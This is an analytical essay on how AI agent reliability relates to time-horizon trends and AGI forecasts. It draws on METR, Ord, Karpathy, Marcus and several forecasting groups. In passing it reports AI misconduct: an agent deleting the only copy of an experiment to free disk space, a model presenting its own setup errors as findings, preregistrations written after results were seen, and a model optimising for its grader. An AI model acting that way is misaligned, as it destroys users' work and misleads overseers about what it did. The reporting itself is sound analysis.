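On this view, agents become reliable at a task some time after they first become capable of it. Their failures on a third of one-day tasks and the doubling of their horizon every four months are part of the same process, and the trend indicates how soon the current failures should become rare.

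The result doesn't depend on Ord's exact curve. With the logistic curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons, each doubling divides failures on short tasks by 1.8 instead of 2, and a tenfold cut takes about 16 months. With the Weibull curve, it takes about 19 months. All three versions hold only if the horizons at different success rates keep doubling together. METR's original paper found that they did, with doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

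The first delay in the table has been about right so far. The best 50% horizon passed three hours between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The 80% horizon passed three hours with Mythos Preview in spring 2026, about four to eight months later. But this comparison covers only the step from 50% to 80%, and METR changed its tasks in between. If the 80% horizon also stalled on other tasks, as it did on OpenAI's own research tasks in 2026, the delay would grow with every doubling of the 50% horizon.

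### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, is less optimistic about the same problem. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would take a decade of work before agents really worked. Engineers describe reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The software company Superagent (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work."

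This argument has the same mathematical form as the trend it seems to oppose. Each added nine of reliability cuts failures tenfold. If each nine takes the same amount of work, and the work proceeds at a steady pace, nines arrive at regular intervals, just as they do when horizons double at a steady rate. The disagreement is about how long those intervals are. At the 0.6 horizon doublings a year that METR found for Tesla's self-driving, each nine takes five and a half years. Karpathy's experience is a good reason to doubt that every field will move as fast as software.

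Superagent's own explanation is much more pessimistic than the quotation. Superagent claims that each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, so the work would double each time. Going from one nine to four would then take seven units of work instead of three. If a unit took 13 months, that would take almost eight years instead of a little over three.

### Where the result breaks

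Some failures may not shrink as horizons grow. Suppose 3% of one-hour tasks are impossible for an agent because it lacks access to a file or the request is too vague, and that it has a 16-hour half-life on the rest. It fails 7.1% of the tasks overall. If the half-life becomes ten times as long, it still fails 3.4%, about half as many. Horizons grow because better models eliminate many repeatable failures, but those caused by the request or the workplace need a different remedy.

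A failure rate measured on one-hour tasks will be too low for ten-hour tasks if each mistake makes others more likely, because the risk of failure then rises as the task goes on. It will be too high if agents that start well tend to finish well. Zhao's results and Ord's second thoughts support different patterns, so a forecaster can't safely assume either.

Rare failures are the hardest to predict because a test may not produce any. METR's current set has 228 tasks. An agent that passed all of them could still have a true failure rate of 1.3% on similar tasks, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 different tasks without a failure. Repeating the same few tasks would help much less, since agents tend to get the same result each time.

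A success rate can also miss the worst failures. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished its task, so the test counted the run as a success. Of the 65 unsafe actions the researchers found in their collection, 75% were irreversible. A longer time horizon wouldn't necessarily make such actions rarer, because the horizon measures only whether the agent completes the task.

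### How checking and recovery help

The step model underestimates agents that can correct their own errors. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate is multiplied by 1 − r, and it can complete jobs about 1/(1 − r) times as long with the same chance of success. For example, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step job. If it repairs nine in ten of its errors, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step job.

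How often agents recover from mistakes depends greatly on the kind of work. In Rahman and colleagues' study, software engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, compared with only 19% for computer-use agents. The software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes, but a failed test or an error message often helped them recover. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

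People may be better than AI systems at keeping small errors from ruining a long task. In METR's original data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would reduce it to about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% for the constant rate because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but under his model the success rate should be squared.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

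Regular checks can make up for a lack of self-correction. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. If the job is split into ten equal parts, each part is checked perfectly, and the agent redoes any that are wrong, it eventually completes the job correctly, in about 111 steps on average. Repeating the whole job until it came out right would take about 273. Even if the check misses 10% of faulty parts, the final result has a 90% chance of being correct.

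This works only if the errors are chance failures and the checker can recognize them. Recognizing them is difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and none found it in more than a third of the failed ones. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, specifically for this job. For each task, Scout chose the most promising of several attempts by an agent:

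| Test | Average single attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (analyzing biological data) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

In Ord's 2025 model, the gain on Terminal-Bench equals almost one doubling of the time horizon, or about four months of progress. The gains on SWE-bench and BixBench equal only two or three weeks of progress, and they require running the agent three times per task on SWE-bench and 16 times on BixBench.

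## How much does a present error say about the distance to general AI?

An error that agents make today is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive, because agents would probably make errors now whether it was five or fifty years away. A failure that hasn't shrunk while other abilities improved is better evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much better it can be.

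Suppose someone starts with equal odds that general AI is near or far. After they see some evidence E, the probability of "near" is:

P(near | E) = P(E | near) / (P(E | near) + P(E | far))

Here P(E | near) is the chance of seeing that evidence if general AI is near, and P(E | far) is the chance of seeing it if general AI is far. The chances in this table are illustrations, not estimates:

| Evidence | Chance if near | Chance if far | Probability of "near" afterwards |
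|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fail as often as they do today | 0.90 | 0.95 | 49% |
| A particular failure has not shrunk in two years of rising capability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% |
| That failure has shrunk | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
| At least one of ten such failures has not shrunk | 0.89 | 1.00 | 47% |

Today's error rate hardly changes the odds that general AI is near, because that rate is about equally likely whether general AI is near or far. A failure that persists halves the probability that it is near. Anyone who accepts those numbers must also accept that a failure that shrinks raises the probability to 67%, since a failure either persists or shrinks.

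In the last row, a critic picks the failure after seeing the new models. If general AI is near and ten failures each have an independent 20% chance of persisting, at least one will persist 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), so finding one is only weak evidence that general AI is far off. An enthusiast who searches for one failure that has vanished learns even less, and the probability stays at about 50%. People get the full value of the evidence only if they name the failure before they see the new models.

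### Why silly mistakes mislead people

When a person gets an easy question wrong, we can usually expect them to struggle with harder ones, because human abilities tend to be correlated. The abilities of AI models are much less correlated. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* credits Karpathy with calling this pattern "jagged intelligence". He wrote in 2024 that models do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, and that it isn't always obvious which is which.

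In the summer of 2025, AI models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several chatbots whether he should walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away, and they told him to walk.

That answer would worry an employer if a person gave it seriously, but from a chatbot it is poor evidence about anything except similar questions. Successes are also narrow evidence. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge, but even such a proof doesn't show that Claude could run a small business.

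### The argument from failure

Critics who infer from today's failures that general AI is far off usually rely on four premises:

1. Some failures persist from one generation of models to the next.
2. A missing component causes them.
3. General AI needs that component.
4. Current methods will not supply it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give the argument only a 41% chance of being sound.

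### Do failures persist?

Marcus has made this case for longer than almost anyone. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that neural networks have trouble applying a rule to cases unlike their training examples. He has since pointed to invented facts and lapses in reasoning in successive generations of language models.

Many well-known failures have nevertheless disappeared or become less common. In spring 2025, no leading model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its designers meant to be easy for people. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores of 95% for GPT-6 Astra and 90% for Claude Fable 5.1. The best agent now acceptably completes about six times as many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects as the best agent did in 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver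 momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

Other failures look much the same as before:

| Failure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Under 5% solved | 95% solved |
| Freelance projects | 2.5% acceptable | About 16% acceptable |
| Simulated robot control | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Storing new information from experience | GPT-4 scored zero | GPT-5 scored zero |
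| Working out what a client wants | A weakness in October 2025 | Still a weakness in November 2026 |

The October 2025 observation in the last row comes from Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, which described OpenAI's first test of professional tasks. Models did well when the prompt contained everything they needed and less well when they had to infer what it left out. Thirteen months later, thezvi wrote of GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble with users' intentions, "We thought those days were behind us". If he is right, a failure can also come back after developers have apparently fixed it.

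Even a long-lasting failure may eventually be fixed. Chatbots' inability to count the r's in "strawberry" was already a standing joke in 2024. An interviewer for Sana Labs remarked to Ethan Mollick that OpenAI had announced a fix only a couple of weeks earlier, although models could by then win gold at math olympiads. Someone who had applied the table's 25% to this failure a few months before the fix would have moved their estimate in the wrong direction.

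Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define a failure. The essay *Infinite midwit* accepts that models have learned to count letters and have stopped recommending glue on pizza, but argues that "a hole in the center" of their abilities is as big as it was in 2022. It calls the missing ability subjective intelligence, which is needed for vague problems with no checkable answer, such as how to live well or write something worth reading. The gap may well be real, but nobody has measured it, and the category is so broad that a model could still be said to fail at it after any number of fixes. A model that once gave clumsy advice and now designs a dull website has "poor judgment" both times, even though it has improved a lot.

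### Does a missing component cause them?

Marcus thinks models lack explicit rules and a stable internal model of how the world works. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the related argument that a child learns how objects behave largely by watching and handling them, while a language model learns mostly from text, which leaves out what everyone already knows. Weeraman's question fits this explanation well, because writers often recommend walking 50 meters but rarely point out that a car left at home can't be repaired at the shop.

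But other causes can produce the same kind of mistake. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so a model asked about the letters in "strawberry" doesn't receive them individually. Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of harness, with no new component in the model. On ShellBench, most of the agents that named the right restaurant but still failed had left out file names that the grader required.

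A single wrong answer could come from a missing world model or from a hasty reading of the question. A critic who blames a missing world model can make the diagnosis more convincing by predicting what else models should get wrong. If models have no grasp of physical situations, they should fail on many new questions like Weeraman's, including ones not written as tricks.

### Does general AI need it?

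Learning from experience is the most persuasive candidate for a necessary component of general AI. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that you can't simply tell a model something and expect it to remember. Patel made the same point in an essay that year. He compared using language models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, so that nobody learns to play however good the notes become.

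Human employees are valuable partly because they learn this way. They find out which supplier is always late and which client hates long emails, and after six months they need much less supervision. A model with no lasting memory may do each task well and still need the same explanations every time.

How much this matters depends on the definition of general AI. ARC Prize's definition, learning any skill as efficiently as a human, requires it. Mollick's definition, being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, may not require it, at least for tasks that someone can fully describe at the start.

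Developers have also found partial substitutes. An agent can save notes to a file, and Journal du Net reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 can each take in about a million tokens at a time, or several hundred thousand words. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness that kept only Astra's notes evidently lost a lot of information, as Patel would expect, but ordinary software recovered it by also preserving the model's hidden reasoning. The games are far shorter than six months in an office, so the result doesn't settle whether the same approach would work for an employee's accumulated knowledge.

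AI models' failure to learn from experience is much stronger evidence that general AI is far off than their silly mistakes are. The failure persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and its cause is fairly clear, since developers normally stop changing a model's internal settings once they release it. Several definitions of general AI also require the ability to learn from experience.

### Can current methods supply it?

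LeCun has long argued that training on more text won't produce human-level intelligence. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he predicted that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, ChatGPT could correctly answer a question about this. LeCun can fairly reply that answering a question about a table is easier than moving one. The robot results are more relevant to that objection, since Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 can control robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. But a score of 64.9% in a simulation is still far from reliable control of a physical robot, and Hindustan Times is repeating the company's account.

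"Current methods" have also changed during this debate. Developers now train models to reason before answering and build harnesses that let models check their work. GPT-3.5 had neither this training nor such a harness. Karpathy's experience shows how quickly a judgment can become outdated. In October 2025 he said that coding agents had been little help in writing Nanochat, his small, simple chatbot. By June 2026 he was working for Anthropic. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* recounts that by then an agent had cut Nanochat's training time by 18% without his help. Making existing code faster is easier in one respect than writing it, because the agent can time each version and keep the fastest.

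*Infinite midwit* offers a reason to expect slower progress on judgment. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers by rewarding the right ones, but questions of taste have no answer key. Developers do already train models on people's preferences between answers, so the essay goes too far in concluding that nobody can train this kind of intelligence. But a model trained this way learns to satisfy its grader, even where the grader has blind spots. This could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra seems to aim for what an AI grader would reward.

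A failure can also look permanent while the abilities behind it improve. For example, an agent might have to meet ten requirements to complete a job. If it meets each one 50% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 0.1% of jobs. At 70% it completes 2.8%, and at 90% it completes 35%. A manager who looked only at completed jobs would see almost no progress until late in the process.

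In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on tasks from Epoch's own work. The models met 65% of the criteria for an employee on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the result of every task. The researchers had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a similar threshold in programming, where agents became good enough to use without looking at the code only when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

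### Competence and performance

People also make mistakes at things they understand. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, a system's underlying knowledge, from performance, what it does. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction when comparing people with machines.

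His examples from psychology show how a fair test can settle whether a failure comes from a missing ability or from some other obstacle. Babies drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which confirmed that he lacked the ability as well as the vocal tract.

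Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For instance, image recognition systems that could choose only from a fixed list of labels called certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". When researchers asked people to choose from labels on the same list, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

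If a machine still does worse than people on a fair test, unfair testing can't explain the difference. Researchers trained nine image recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine did little or no better than chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The labels and images were equally simple for both, so Firestone concludes that those networks lacked the ability.

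An error is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model succeeds once someone removes an unrelated obstacle without giving away the answer. For example, a tester who asks how many r's are in "strawberry" can fairly spell the word out letter by letter, but can't tell the model that there are three. An error also counts less against the model if people make the same mistake under the same conditions. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation".

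Success can mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting competence that a system lacks. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified skin cancers from photographs partly by detecting rulers, which were more common in pictures of malignant tumors.

In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra itself mistook failures caused by its experimental setup for evidence of what other models could do. In a pilot experiment, it set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and run the test again.

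The excuse also has a more practical limit. Firestone was asking whether machines process information as people do, not whether they can do a job. A forgetful agent may have all the knowledge its work requires, but its employer still has to deal with what it forgot. Under any definition of general AI that includes doing the work, a performance limit is a shortfall until someone can remove it.

A real gap in competence also doesn't show that general AI is decades away. The networks that couldn't tell same from different dated from before 2020. Models with a different design now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, which depend heavily on relations between shapes.

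### A diagnostic

Repeated runs can help show which kind of failure an agent has. A high pass@k (success at least once in k attempts) with a low pass^k (success every time) usually means that the agent has the ability but uses it inconsistently. A low pass@k means that something is missing, though not necessarily from the model:

| Result | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High pass@k, low pass^k | The agent uses an existing ability inconsistently | Whether guessing could produce the successes |
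| Low pass@k | A missing ability, a poor harness or a faulty test | Another harness, a skilled person's attempt with the same files, and the grading |

The chatbots in Humanity's First Exam mostly fit the first row, because even the weaker ones could answer nearly every kind of question at least once. Astra's failures on ShellBench fit the second row more closely, because it failed all three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks.

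The method can give the wrong result in both rows. On a yes-or-no question, an agent that flips a coin has a pass@4 of 94% and a pass^4 of 6%, so it appears to have an inconsistent ability when it has none. And a low pass@k after a few attempts doesn't rule out that the agent occasionally succeeds.

The two patterns should also respond differently to more training. Developers often improve a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This works best when the model already succeeds sometimes. If it never does, there is nothing to reward, and the developers need easier practice tasks, demonstrations or a new method. An inconsistent agent is therefore probably closer to dependable work than one that never succeeds, provided someone can tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

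### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick's trial in November 2026 shows how hard that can be. For One Useful Thing, he gave Claude Fable 5.2 a range of difficult projects and judged that it completed several at an expert level. With no feedback, it made a short film out of code. It also turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console with six games, on the first try and apparently without any public instructions for the device.

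Mollick then asked Fable to create a fun version of a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's website covered the 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick found no major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. Its explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice were confident, but didn't take into account what Auden himself had said about them. Fable didn't catch any of these faults itself, though it corrected each one within minutes of being told.

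An economics paper by Fable had similar problems. Fable estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its registration fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was close to a real contribution, but it was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

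The quick corrections show that Fable had the technical ability to build a better website, but not that it had the judgment, because Mollick supplied that when he told it what was wrong. His feedback is more like telling a model how many r's are in a word than like spelling out the word. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste. Running the original request ten times would help test Fable's judgment. If a few of the websites were lively from the start, Fable would have the judgment but use it inconsistently.

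An earlier project suggests that Claude models can sometimes recognize the limits of what they know. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) describes how Fable 5.1 reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogs. It placed about 5,000 books among 27,000 shelf slots, labeled every book "certain", "guess" or "unknown", and used fog to mark the bookcases it couldn't see. Its successor's readings of Auden's poems had no such labels.

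Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", a label he had already used for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Those earlier models were unreliable enough that it often took an expert to tell where they could be trusted. By November 2026, he no longer thought the problem was simple errors or hallucinations, and he found the remaining weaknesses harder to describe. The failures he was labelling had changed in 19 months, and he wondered, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase would last.

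## How do forecasters weigh reliability against trends?

In 2026, well-informed forecasters put general AI anywhere from 2027 to around 2050, and all of them know that agents are unreliable. Some treat reliability as a threshold and calculate when the capability trend will reach it. Others define general AI so strictly that occasional success hardly counts. Critics take the failures as a sign that the models lack something important, or that companies will adopt them slowly. Forecasting sites combine these views into one date.

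### Reliability as a level to reach

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed forecasts based on time horizons. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because a forecast may peak early and still leave a large chance of much later dates.

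The group's first milestone is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Each forecaster dates this milestone by deciding how long an AI's 80% time horizon would have to be, then estimating when the trend will reach that length. Kokotajlo originally required three years of human work. That number is his judgment of how well an AI would have to do on METR's tasks before it could replace engineers, whose work is messier than those tasks.

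An 80% success rate is a strict requirement for replacing a whole department because the tasks are so long. In Ord's 2025 model, where the risk of failure is constant, an agent that completes three-year tasks 80% of the time would fail about one eight-hour task in 3,400. An agent that completes one-year tasks at the same rate would fail about one in 1,100. Real agents don't fit that model well, so these figures are rough, but they show how requiring 80% success on very long tasks can amount to requiring a much higher success rate on ordinary work.

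In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had also shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5.

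The update doesn't say how much of Kokotajlo's shift came from each change, but a simple extrapolation gives an idea. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 13.7 | early 2032 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 13.7 | mid-2030 |
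| 1 year | 4 months | 12.1 | late 2029 |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by about 21 months, and the lower requirement by only about six. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than these because, in his full model, progress speeds up as AI does more of the research.

Opus 4.6 affected his forecast twice, because it was evidence of a faster trend and also led him to lower the requirement. Making both changes is reasonable if he learned from using the model that an AI with a shorter horizon than he had thought necessary could replace engineers. But a forecaster who lowers the requirement whenever a model is impressive will count the same progress twice.

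The success rate chosen can matter far more than the choice between one year and three. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. Under a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of two working years would imply a 90% horizon of about 15 weeks, so the forecast assumes that success drops below 90% on much shorter tasks. Someone who has to rely on each result could still give these systems only short jobs, even if they could be considered superhuman by users who only need a program that works half the time.

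### From task length to the pace of research

By November, the AI Futures Project had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI companies will have a superhuman AI researcher. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

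Their main reason was METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Lifland and colleagues used this result to filter the many possible futures produced by their existing model, which vary in assumptions such as how quickly AI improves at choosing research directions. They kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining futures than in most of those they had first kept.

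They also tried several simpler methods:

| What the method extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up AI gives per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

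These dates agree fairly closely, but the methods aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic over the same few months, so a mistake about how much AI was helping there could affect them all.

Under the old model, a speed-up this large by November also had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Such a surprising observation can mean that either the model or the observation is wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the old model's 4% would then put the chance that the speed-up is real at only 25%. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust METR's report more than their old model. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

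Naam cites another possible explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of the acceleration appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the trend is still faster than before, but AI is contributing less to its own improvement, and there is less reason to expect the trend to keep speeding up.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the new forecast but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless people act to slow development. He thinks many of the people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving.

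None of these methods measures reliability directly. The definition implies it, since a company wouldn't replace its researchers with an AI that often wasted months on mistaken experiments. An overall speed-up also reflects some of the time lost to failures, because research gets no faster if employees spend all the time they save on corrections. But a company can work much faster with an unreliable AI as long as people catch its mistakes, so a speed-up is good evidence of how well AI works as an assistant and weaker evidence of what would happen without those people.

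### A demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), reports much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts AI as general only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast this for 2050 and the median superforecaster for 2047.

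Those dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that it exists. Multiplying this by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives about a 40% chance overall, so the date by which general AI is as likely as not would be after 2050.

The word "every" makes this definition particularly strict. An AI that outperforms nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers doesn't qualify if it is still worse than a good event planner, however well it does in mathematics. The date therefore depends on the occupation in which AI improves most slowly. Any professional in the top tenth is also likely to be dependable, so an AI whose work was brilliant on some days and useless on others would have trouble qualifying.

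But a strict definition can't explain the whole difference from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and that standard is about as demanding. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. Timing may be part of the reason, since the institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic.

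### Failures as a sign of missing parts or slow adoption

When Karpathy gave his ten-year forecast for agents in October 2025, Patel asked him what the bottlenecks were, and Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027* and had already predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. They were all forecasting the same milestone, so different definitions can't explain the gap.

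Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer." Claude Opus 4.5 had just made coding agents useful to him and many others. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that this happened without any visible progress on the supposed obstacles, such as learning continuously from experience. More data, computing power and training had made mistakes rare enough that delegating a well-specified programming task was faster than doing it yourself.

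This counts against the view that coding agents needed a new component before they could be useful. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI employee would need one, since employees can't rely on someone to describe every task fully and check the result. Karpathy's change of mind was also about programming, so it doesn't by itself shorten his ten-year forecast.

Marcus has bet Miles Brundage that AI will not complete eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. He could win and still be wrong that AI needs a new approach, because seven completed tasks would be major progress from Astra's one or two.

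Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades, because organizations have to change how they work and move cautiously where mistakes could do serious harm. On this view, an agent that fails one time in 50 might be a great technical achievement but still unusable for issuing prescriptions. Kapoor also worked on the Princeton reliability study.

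Slow adoption would delay general AI if the definition requires AI to be doing most economically valuable work, but not if it only requires AI to be able to do it. If a hospital takes ten years to approve a capable system, the delay affects patients and profits but doesn't change what the system can do.

In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, 80,000 Hours combines the two concerns in what it considers the strongest case against rapid progress. AI may become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at long, vague projects, because developers can't quickly check the results of such projects and so can't easily train models on them. If most jobs consist largely of such work, people remain the bottleneck. For example, if coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10)), and even instantaneous coding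 would only double the engineer's productivity.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce the risks from AI, doesn't find this case convincing enough to rule out general AI by 2030. It argues that AI is also improving quickly at longer and messier tasks, though from a lower starting point. But it accepts that unreliability and trouble with context explain why AI still can't do most jobs.

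### Combining everything in one date

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can predict a date for general AI and update it as they learn more. The site combines the predictions, so the result doesn't show how much weight forecasters give to reliability. The questions also have unusual requirements, which can make the dates misleading.

Metaculus' question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass four tests: a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, the mathematics section of the SAT, and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. By late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028, later than it had been a year earlier, even though AI had improved enormously on almost every benchmark during that year.

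One explanation is that the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the tests. Leading models have been able to do SAT mathematics for years, but the question also requires a Turing test like the one in the Loebner Prize, which no longer runs. Somebody would have to organize a suitable test and show that a single system passes all four tests. A forecaster could therefore think today's models are already capable enough and still expect to wait two years.

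The date can also become later just because time passes. Suppose a forecaster always thinks there is a 25% chance that the question will be settled in the next year. Their median is then always about 2.4 years away, so it moves back by a year for every year the question remains unsettled. Such a shift is not evidence that forecasters have become more worried about unreliable agents.

The site's question on the first full general AI system is harder because it adds a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, a two-hour Turing test, and tests of expert knowledge and programming. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the question's median forecast moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. That 28-month shift is too large for the passage of time alone to explain. By late July 2026, the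 median had moved earlier, to October 2032. The robotics requirement could account for some of the remaining wait, and it has little to do with whether an agent can be trusted with office work.

### How the weights changed

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives several reasons why forecasters pushed back their predicted dates for general AI in the second half of 2025. Early that year, many people had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would make them good at everything else. By the end of the year, the models were much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event. Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists had predicted, but more useful at the rate sceptics had predicted.

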